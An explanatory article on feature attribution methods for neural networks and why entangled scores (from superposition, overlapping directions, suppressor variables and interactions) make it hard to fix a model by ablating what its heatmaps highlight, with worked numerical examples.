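# Superposition of feature attributions and the difficulty of changing a model by its explanations

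## What feature attributions are and how they are used to change a model

A feature attribution splits one output of a machine-learning model into contributions, one for each part of the input or each unit inside the model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and software draws the contributions as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use attributions to find out what a prediction depends on, and some then change the model where the scores are high. Such changes can go wrong when the score is an entangled attribution, meaning that it combines the contributions of several properties of the input. "Superposition of feature attributions" is not an established term for this; papers use the terms "entangled explanations", "entangled concepts" or "interference".

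The standard example of a model that needed changing comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network on this benchmark with an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small patches of an image in a long list of statistics and applies a linear decision rule to the list. On the class "horse", average precision was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier, so the test results gave no reason to suspect either model. But in the heatmaps, the network's highest scores were on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were on a copyright tag in the lower left corner of the picture.

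About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and for almost a decade nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. The tag is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with the label in the training data but has no causal link to it. Researchers call a model that relies on such a feature a Clever Hans model, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

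Removing the tag would not have repaired this classifier, because it would still have mistaken hurdles for horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps of all the horse pictures and found four strategies: the classifier relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding surroundings, on a tag in portrait-format pictures, or on a tag in landscape-format pictures. The tag appears in only one horse picture out of five, so it cannot alone account for an average precision of 80%, and riders and hurdles must account for much of the rest.

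### How the scores come about

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution in a way that covers most methods. The definition uses a model $F$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into one number, such as the score for "horse", and a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting (for pictures, often a black image). An attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to the baseline. This contribution is usually called relevance. The definition does not specify how to calculate $a_i$, and methods differ in how they do it.

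*Gradient times input* carries over a habit from linear models, where analysts multiply each coefficient by the value of its variable. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, so the gradient takes their place:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This requires a single backward pass through the network, but the gradient only describes how the model behaves very close to $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues show the weakness with a model of one variable, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. But the function is flat above $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and $x$ receives no relevance, even though the change in $x$ caused the whole rise.

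*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a relevance of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, the gradient is computed at 20 to 300 points along the line.

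The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $n$ features in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ are present, measured from the output when none are:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

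The bracketed term is the amount feature $i$ adds to a group of features already present, and the weights average this amount over every order in which the features could be added. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ evaluations, which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so software approximates it. The calculation also requires a definition of "absent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), distinguishes replacing absent features with reference values from averaging over their likely values given the features that are present. The two approaches agree only when the features are statistically independent.

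Correct calculations can thus give different answers for the same prediction. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each variable one half, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey use the example of $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where integrated gradients gives each variable one half from the baseline $(0, 0)$ but gives everything to $x_2$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$.

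*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which produced the heatmaps in the horse case, needs neither a path nor subsets. It starts with the output score as the relevance of the output neuron and passes it backwards layer by layer. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$ to its activation (typically activation times weight):

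$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevance 4 and 2. The procedure ends at the pixels. The rule has several versions, including some for models other than neural networks, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could apply it to a Fisher vector classifier.

With integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP, the scores add up to the model's output, or to the difference between that output and the baseline output. Papers call this property conservation, completeness or efficiency.

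$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x') \qquad \text{or, for LRP,} \qquad \sum_i R_i = F(x)$$

For LRP this holds at every layer, since each neuron passes on exactly what it receives. For integrated gradients it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Gradient times input does not conserve the output in general, as the flat function above shows. It does so in ReLU networks without bias terms, where Sarpong and Commey note that it coincides with a common form of LRP.

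Conservation requires the scores to add up to a fixed total, so each score can be read as a share of that total. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) says that it ensures "a complete accounting" of the change in the output. But conservation fixes only the total, which stays the same when relevance moves from one pixel to another or when scores are pooled. Lapuschkin and colleagues add the scores of the three colour channels to get one score per pixel, and they add up the pixel scores of a whole region when they need a coarser picture. The separate scores cannot be recovered from these sums.

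### Features inside the model

The scores above belong to input features: pixels, words or the columns of a table. Someone who wants to change a model usually has something else in mind, such as the tag or the hurdle. The word "feature" on its own refers to a property of this kind, one that the model represents or uses, and a concept is a feature that a person can name. To get closer to such properties, researchers also compute attributions for units inside the network. LRP produces these on its way to the pixels. Integrated gradients has an extension called conductance, which Sarpong and Commey give for a hidden neuron $h$ in a form equivalent to

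$$\mathrm{Cond}_h = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h} \, \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

with all derivatives taken along the line from baseline to input. The sum measures how fast the neuron's activation changes along the line, and the factor in front measures how strongly the output reacts to the neuron. Over all neurons of a layer, the conductances again add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

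A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. When researchers generated images to activate such a neuron strongly, they found only cats and cars. If the neuron were responding to a shared property such as sleekness, the images should also have included snakes and ferrets. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and they are common. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

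The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in a layer's activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength $x_i$. A space with $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but when $m$ is large, it can hold far more if the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees.

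To test whether training uses that room, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that compress $n$ features into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and reconstruct them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. When a network with two dimensions is given five features that are active most of the time, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are sparse, meaning each is zero in most examples, the network stores additional features along overlapping directions.

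The price is interference. Reading feature $i$ off the layer by means of its direction gives

$$W_i \cdot h = \lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j) \, x_j$$

and the second term comes from other features. If five directions of length 1 fan out evenly in a plane, neighbours stand 72 degrees apart, and a fully active feature shows up with a strength of 0.31 in the reading of each neighbour. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove small errors of this kind, and sparse features are seldom active together, so the network loses little. Elhage and colleagues worked with synthetic data and write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

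Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Chan notes that a network may let one neuron represent two features that are strongly correlated in the data, or may store its features at right angles along directions that do not line up with the neurons. Rotating the axes would then separate the features completely, which is impossible under superposition. He has not demonstrated this in a real model, and he thinks superposition causes a substantial part of what researchers observe. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that a neuron that responds to two senses of a word such as "bank" may be responding to the word itself, although standard metrics would count the overlap as superposition.

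Because single neurons are unreliable, researchers who want to change a model often look for directions in a layer's activations instead. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that researchers fit from examples with and without a labelled concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

### From an explanation to a change

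To change a model by its explanations, researchers first compute attributions for a number of predictions and use the high scores to choose what to change, such as a patch of pixels, a neuron or a direction. They then make an intervention, a deliberate change meant to alter the model's use of a feature. Finally, they check that the model has stopped using that feature and has kept its other abilities. An ablation is an intervention that sets a unit, direction or feature to zero or to a reference value. Collateral damage is harm to features that the intervention did not target.

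There are five places to intervene. The right-hand column shows what each would involve for the copyright tag.

| Place | What changes | For the copyright tag |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The data for a single prediction | Paint over the tag before classifying the picture |
| Activations | Internal values while the model runs | Set the units or the direction that respond to the tag to zero |
| Weights | The stored parameters | Edit the parameters that let the tag raise the "horse" score |
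| Training loss | The quantity that training minimises | Penalise relevance in the corner with the tag, then retrain |
| Training data | The examples | Remove the tags or paste them onto pictures of every class, then retrain |

Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the input, which showed that the classifier depended on the tag but did not change the classifier. Editing the weights changes it permanently, whereas a change to the activations has to be repeated at every prediction. With a new loss or new data, training determines what the classifier uses instead of the tag, which could easily be the hurdles.

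Anyone choosing a target assumes that each score belongs to one feature, wherever the intervention happens. If a neuron has high relevance because of the tag and the rider together, ablating it removes both. A score also differs from the effect of an intervention. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods measure association relative to some reference, and that interpreting the scores causally requires assumptions that authors rarely state.

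A score can mix features even without superposition. Superposition concerns how a layer stores features, and a score can be entangled, meaning that it adds several features together, even in a layer with room for all of them. Suppose a layer has two units and the model represents two features, a rider with strength 3 and a tag with strength 1. One unit holds their sum, 4, the other holds their difference, 2, and the "horse" score equals the sum. The rider has the direction $(1, 1)$ and the tag has the direction $(1, -1)$. These are at right angles, so there is no superposition and no interference. Yet an attribution to the units gives the sum unit a relevance of 4, of which 3 comes from the rider and 1 from the tag. Setting that unit to zero to remove the tag also removes the rider's share, and the score falls to 0. Removing the tag's direction instead changes the activations from $(4, 2)$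 to $(3, 3)$ and leaves the rider's share of the score, 3, but that direction can't be determined from the relevances of the two units, 4 and 0.

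## How the relevance of several features ends up in one score

An attribution score can mix features for four reasons. Several concepts may lie in the same pixel, where the attribution method adds up their relevance. The model may store two features along overlapping directions. The data may contain a suppressor variable, an input that holds no information about the target but helps the model clean up another input. The model may also combine two inputs so that neither has an effect without the other, and the method then has to divide their joint effect between them. A better attribution method can remove the mixing that the old method caused, but not the overlapping directions in the model or the suppressors in the data.

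### Several concepts in one pixel

A heatmap has one number per pixel, although the model may have used that pixel in several ways. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from the image classifier VGG16. In one picture, its evidence for "basketball" came from the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. A standard heatmap shows all of this in the same colour.

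To describe the mixing, they assume that a layer inside the network has a separate group of neurons $h_k$ for each concept $k$. Attribution then takes two steps. The first divides the output among the concepts, which gives each concept a relevance $R_k$. The second divides each $R_k$ among the pixels, which gives $R_{pk}$, the joint contribution of pixel $p$ and concept $k$. Under some assumptions about the model and the attribution method, the ordinary pixel score is the sum over concepts:

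$$R_p = \sum_k R_{pk}$$

For gradient times input, this is just the chain rule. If each group is a single neuron and every path from the pixels to the output $y$ runs through these neurons, then

$$x_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p} = \sum_k x_p \, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_p} \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_k}$$

Each term on the right belongs to one concept, but the heatmap shows only the total.

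Suppose the copyright tag from the horse pictures covers part of a hurdle in one picture and part of a car's bumper in another. The table gives invented contributions to the "horse" score.

| Patch | From the tag | From the object behind it | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag over a hurdle | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hurdle without a tag | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tag over a bumper | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The two hurdle patches look the same in the heatmap. If the contributions simply add up, a developer who paints over the tagged hurdle lowers the "horse" score by 3, although the tag accounts for only 2. The bumper patch is harder to deal with, because the bumper counts against "horse" and cancels the tag exactly. If a developer retrains the model with a penalty on relevance in that patch, the penalty will be zero and the model can go on using the tag. Taking absolute values afterwards does not help, because the method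 has already added the contributions.

In this example, the model represents the tag, hurdle and bumper in separate neurons, so the mixing comes only from the attribution method. A method that reported $R_{pk}$ would show the tag's relevance of 2 in both pictures. But Chormai and colleagues note that most layers of a real network are large and mainly unstructured collections of neurons, so a developer would first have to find the concepts in them.

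### Overlapping directions

Attributions to neurons run into a different problem if the model stores its features along directions that overlap. Take a layer with two neurons and two features, which have the directions

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. When both features are active at strength 1, the activation vector is their sum, $a = (1.6, 0.8)$. The model computes its output with the weights $w = (2, -1)$:

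$$w \cdot a = 2 \times 1.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 2.4$$

Feature $f_1$ contributes $w \cdot f_1 = 2$ to this output, and $f_2$ contributes $w \cdot f_2 = 0.4$. The neuron scores, activation times weight, are 3.2 and −0.8. They add up to 2.4, as conservation requires, but neither equals the contribution of a single feature. The first neuron's score is the sum of 2 from $f_1$ and 1.2 from $f_2$, while the second neuron's score comes entirely from $f_2$. Anyone who looked only at the second neuron would conclude that $f_2$ lowers the output, although $f_2$ raises it by 0.4 overall.

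Now suppose a developer wants to remove $f_1$ and keep $f_2$, which should leave an output of 0.4. A natural way is to project out $f_1$, that is, to subtract everything in the activations that points along it:

$$a - (f_1 \cdot a)\, f_1 = (1.6, 0.8) - 1.6 \, (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$$

The output is now −0.8. The reading $f_1 \cdot a = 1.6$ is the sum of $f_1$'s true strength, 1, and 0.6 of interference from $f_2$. Projection removes both. The extra 0.6 would have added 1.2 to the output, which is the difference between 0.4 and −0.8.

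The damage is easier to see on an input where only $f_2$ is active. The intervention should do nothing there, because there is no $f_1$ to remove, but projection changes the activations from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 0.8)$ and the output from 0.4 to −0.8.

For an exact removal, the developer needs a vector that responds to $f_1$ and ignores $f_2$. Mathematicians call it the dual vector of $f_1$. It must satisfy $d_1 \cdot f_1 = 1$ and $d_1 \cdot f_2 = 0$. The first condition fixes its first entry at 1, and the second then requires $0.6 + 0.8\,t = 0$ for the other entry $t$, so $d_1 = (1, -0.75)$. This vector reads $f_1$ at its true strength, $d_1 \cdot a = 1.6 - 0.6 = 1$. Subtracting that amount of $f_1$ gives

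$$a - (d_1 \cdot a)\, f_1 = (1.6, 0.8) - 1 \, (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8)$$

and the output is 0.4, as intended. When only $f_2$ is active, the reading is 0 and nothing changes.

The removal measures the feature with $d_1$ and subtracts it along $f_1$. Projecting out $d_1$ alone gives a different result, because what remains always points along $f_2$, and part of $f_1$ becomes additional $f_2$. The table compares the outputs.

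| Intervention | Both active | Only $f_2$ active | Only $f_1$ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Project out $f_1$ | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Project out $d_1$ | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Measure with $d_1$, subtract $f_1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Neuroscientists know this pair of vectors from brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish an activation pattern, which gives the strength of a signal in each measurement channel, from an extraction filter, which gives the weights that recover the signal from the channels. In the example, $f_1$ is a pattern and $d_1$ is a filter. With the patterns as the columns of a matrix $A$, the filters are the rows of its inverse:

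$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter for $f_1$ therefore also depends on $f_2$, so a developer who knows only the direction of the feature to be removed cannot calculate the filter. Two features fit into two dimensions, so this is interference without superposition. If a third feature lay in the same plane, no vector could read $f_1$ without also picking up at least one of the other two.

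### Suppressor variables

A filter often needs weight on a channel that does not contain the signal at all. Haufe and colleagues show this with two channels,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

where $s$ is the signal that a classifier should recover and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat in a brain recording. The weights $(1, -1)$ recover the signal perfectly, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The second channel has as much weight as the first, although it holds no information about $s$.

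With $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, their scores are 4 and −3, and the output is 1. The score of $x_1$ combines 1 from the signal with 3 from the disturbance, and the score of $x_2$ cancels that 3. A developer who checks the data and finds no relation between $x_2$ and the target might think $x_2$ is spurious and delete it. The output then rises from 1 to 4 because nothing cancels the disturbance.

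The useless channel can even get the larger weight. In another example, Haufe and colleagues simulated two classes whose averages differ only in the first channel, with noise that is correlated between the two channels. The first channel's correlation with the class label was 0.83, and the second's was 0.04. The best linear classifier reached 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave in place what should have been removed.

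Suppressors result from how the data are generated, and a model has to use them to predict as well as possible. A model retrained on the same data would therefore use them again. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. Lighting or weather can play the same role in images.

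How do attribution methods treat such an input? Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated this for a simple classification problem. The first input is the class (−1 or 1) plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, the second is noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. The best linear classifier has the weights $\alpha$ and $-\alpha c s_1 / s_2$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The second input then receives these scores:

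| Method | What it measures | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | $-\alpha c s_1 / s_2$ |
| Pixel flipping | Extra error when the input's weight is zero | $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Permutation importance | Extra error when the input's values are shuffled | $2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the input with the output | 0 |

The pixel-flipping score is the amount of noise that the suppressor had been cancelling. Shuffling the suppressor's values doubles the score, because the old noise returns and the shuffled values add new noise of the same size.

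Wilming and colleagues count every non-zero entry in the last column as an error, because they define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the target in the data. The scores still describe the model accurately, because it uses the suppressor and its error grows without it. They become misleading when a developer takes them as evidence that the model has learned something spurious. Wilming and colleagues point out that attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, such as a watermark that appears with one class. The distinction is crucial when changing a model, because removing a confounder can make the model more reliable on new data, while removing a suppressor makes it worse.

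A recent experiment suggests that heatmaps separate the two poorly in practice. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third, none did. The watermark helped to predict the class only in the first version. Networks trained on that version relied on the watermark, since their AUROC (the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermarks in the test images were no longer associated with either class.

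Clark and colleagues then measured how much relevance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area, relative to the average over the picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variance in this measure, while the kind of training data explained at most 3%. Heatmaps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter, and they conclude that the scores mainly follow conspicuous edges.

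However, some of the relevance in the watermark area may reflect a real effect on the output. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on pictures with them, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had the mark. The measure also uses absolute values, so it can't show whether the mark pushed the prediction towards "dog". Still, high relevance on a watermark is weak evidence that a model learned to depend on it. The evidence for the horse tag is stronger because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the tag in and out of pictures and saw the classification change.

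#### Corrections for suppressors

The remedy of Haufe and colleagues is to convert the filter back into a pattern. For a single output $\hat{s}$, the score of input $j$ becomes

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

In the two-channel example, the conversion gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. It works for linear models, and two papers from 2025 extend it.

In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) study models that sum one curve $f_i(x_i)$ per input, and sometimes terms for pairs of inputs. A suppressor also gets a curve that is not flat, so the curves do not reliably show how each input relates to the target, although analysts often read them that way. Their method, PatternGAM, takes the covariance between each curve and the model's whole output, then rescales the curve by fitting it alone to the target. On XAI-TRIS,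 a benchmark of synthetic images in which the informative pixels are known, they report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of the curves.

They also applied the method to COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, and to the hospital records of MIMIC-IV. In slides on the MIMIC-IV results, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show that the model used one input that was uninformative about mortality, and used another, which was somewhat informative, in the opposite direction. The correct attributions for real records are unknown, so these cases illustrate the method without testing it.

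*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method for non-linear models in general. It first approximates the model near one input by a linear function with weights $w$. These weights can come from the gradient or from LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. PatternLocal then calculates the covariance between each $x_j$ and the linear function's output over real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.

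The toy case has three inputs, $x = (s_1 + d, \; s_2 - d, \; d)$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best decision function is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. Its gradient is $(s_2, \; s_1, \; s_1 - s_2)$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$ this is $(1, 2, 1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ scores as high as $x_1$. PatternLocal turns the scores into $(1, 2, 0)$, up to a common factor. But this calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the selected examples would hardly show that the three inputs share $d$, and the suppressor would keep most of its score.

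Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64-by-64-pixel XAI-TRIS pictures, in which small block shapes determine the class and smoothed background noise creates suppressors. PatternLocal did clearly better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and smoothed noise, simple edge filters, which do not use the model, did as well or better. The sharp outlines of the shapes in this benchmark favour such filters. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where clear edges were missing, the filters failed in the examples shown and PatternLocal's scores lay closer to the lesions. The researchers tuned the settings of all methods against the known correct answer, which a developer with a real model would not have. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, preferably with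 objects in similar positions across pictures.

These corrections identify which inputs carry information about the target, but they are a poor guide to what a developer can safely remove. In the two-channel example, the corrected score of $x_2$ is 0, yet deleting $x_2$ changes the output from 1 to 4. Conversely, if the classifier ignored a third channel containing a noisy copy of $s$, that channel's covariance with the output would be positive, although deleting it would not change the output.

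Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that suppressors affect Shapley values too. In their example, a doctor measures the blood glucose $G$ of a patient who has eaten breakfast:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. A patient with a glucose value of 140 has a 93% probability of diabetes if the intake was 60, but only 2% if it was 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. The Shapley value of $C$ is therefore negative when intake is high, as if carbohydrates protected against diabetes. If a developer deleted $C$ to remove this absurd result, the remaining model would give both patients a probability of 61%.

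Their correction changes what it means to know the other inputs. The ordinary calculation observes the glucose value, whereas cc-Shapley imagines that someone has set it by hand:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

If the doctor fixes the glucose value artificially, breakfast no longer helps explain it, and the relevance of $C$ is 0. The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and data alone are not always enough to determine it. An expert may be able to draw the diagram for a table of medical measurements, but drawing one for pixels or neurons is much harder.

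### Interactions

Martin and Haufe also object to corrections that relate each input to the target separately, because these can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither input alone predicts the target better than guessing, so a rule that requires a statistical association with the target scores both 0, although together they determine it. The objection is weaker against PatternLocal, which works near one particular input and gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ non-zero scores in its toy case.

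Methods that do register a combined effect have to divide it somehow. Take $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with 0 as the value of an absent input. The output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which $x_1$ can join:

$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5$$

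By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets a score of 0.5. A developer who sets $x_1$ to zero and expects to lose half the output will lose all of it. If $x_1$ marks a spurious feature and $x_2$ a legitimate one, this change also removes the legitimate feature's effect.

Other models give the same scores at the same input and react differently to the same change:

| Model | Output at $(1, 1)$ | Shapley value of each input | Drop when one input is removed |
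|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last model, either input alone produces the full output. If one input is a spurious feature, removing it doesn't change the output while the other is present, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

The general rule for two inputs follows from writing the output as

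$$v = c_0 + c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + c_{12} z_1 z_2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The Shapley value of the first input is $c_1 + c_{12}/2$, while removing it from the full input lowers the output by $c_1 + c_{12}$. The score is wrong as a forecast by half the interaction term, which is 1 for the product, 0 for the sum and −1 for the model in which either input suffices.

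The interaction is part of the model, but the equal split comes from the attribution method. Gradient times input gives each factor of the product a score of 1, which matches the effect of removing that factor, but the scores then add up to 2 while the output is 1. In this case, no pair of scores can both add up to the output and match the effect of removing each factor.

The numbers also depend on the value that replaces a removed input. If that value is 0.5 instead of 0, removing one factor lowers the product by 0.5, and each factor has a Shapley value of 0.375. A developer who plans an ablation should at least compute the attribution with the replacement value the ablation will use.

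Comparing the outputs with each input removed separately and with both removed can distinguish the three models in the table, which two scores cannot do even with matching replacement values. For $n$ inputs, testing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ further runs of the model and may still miss interactions among three or more inputs.

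## Checking whether an attribution predicts the effect of an intervention

A developer who ablates a unit because of its high relevance expects the output to change by roughly the unit's score. This expectation is exactly right for some interventions, but for others the score doesn't even predict whether the output will rise or fall. How well the score predicts the effect depends on the attribution method, the size of the change and the model. Developers can often check the prediction by trying the intervention on a sample of inputs before they change the model permanently.

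### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the scores of many popular methods can be no better than guessing for predicting a model's behaviour. The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. Completeness, the conservation property, fixes the sum of the scores. Linearity requires that when a model adds up one function per input, $F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of each input depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, meet both conditions.

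The theorems also need a moderately rich class of models, in which a function can bend near the input in question and compensate for the bend elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Even networks with one input and one or two ReLU units are enough to show the problem:

$$F_A(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad F_B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5), \quad F_C(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

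All three output 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so a complete method must give $x$ a relevance of 1 in each.

| Model | Relevance of $x$ | Gradient at $x = 2$ | Change in output when $x$ becomes 1.5 | Change in output when $x$ becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_A$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| $F_B$ | 1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| $F_C$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A developer who plans to lower $x$ to 1.5 can't tell from the relevance whether the output will fall, rise or stay the same.

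The argument also applies to models with many inputs and to methods that average over a range of baseline values. In a model that adds up one function per input, the relevance score of input $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline values. One can change the shape of $f_j$ around $x_j$ while keeping $f_j(x_j)$ fixed, then adjust $f_j$ further away to restore the average. All the relevance scores stay the same, but the model reacts differently to small and medium changes in $x_j$.

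"No better than guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a developer has a rule that looks at the scores and answers "lowering $x$ raises the output" with probability $p$. Because $F_A$ and $F_B$ have the same scores, $p$ is the same for both. The rule is right about $F_B$ with probability $p$, which is its sensitivity, and right about $F_A$ with probability $1 - p$, which is its specificity. If both quantities refer to the least favourable model in the class, then

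$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and a coin that ignores the scores already reaches 1. The same reasoning applies to the search for spurious features. $F_C$ does not react to small changes in $x$ at all, yet its score is the same as that of $F_A$, which does.

This worst-case result proves that such pairs of models exist, but it does not show how often training produces a network like $F_B$. A developer who has only the scores cannot rule out that their network is like $F_B$.

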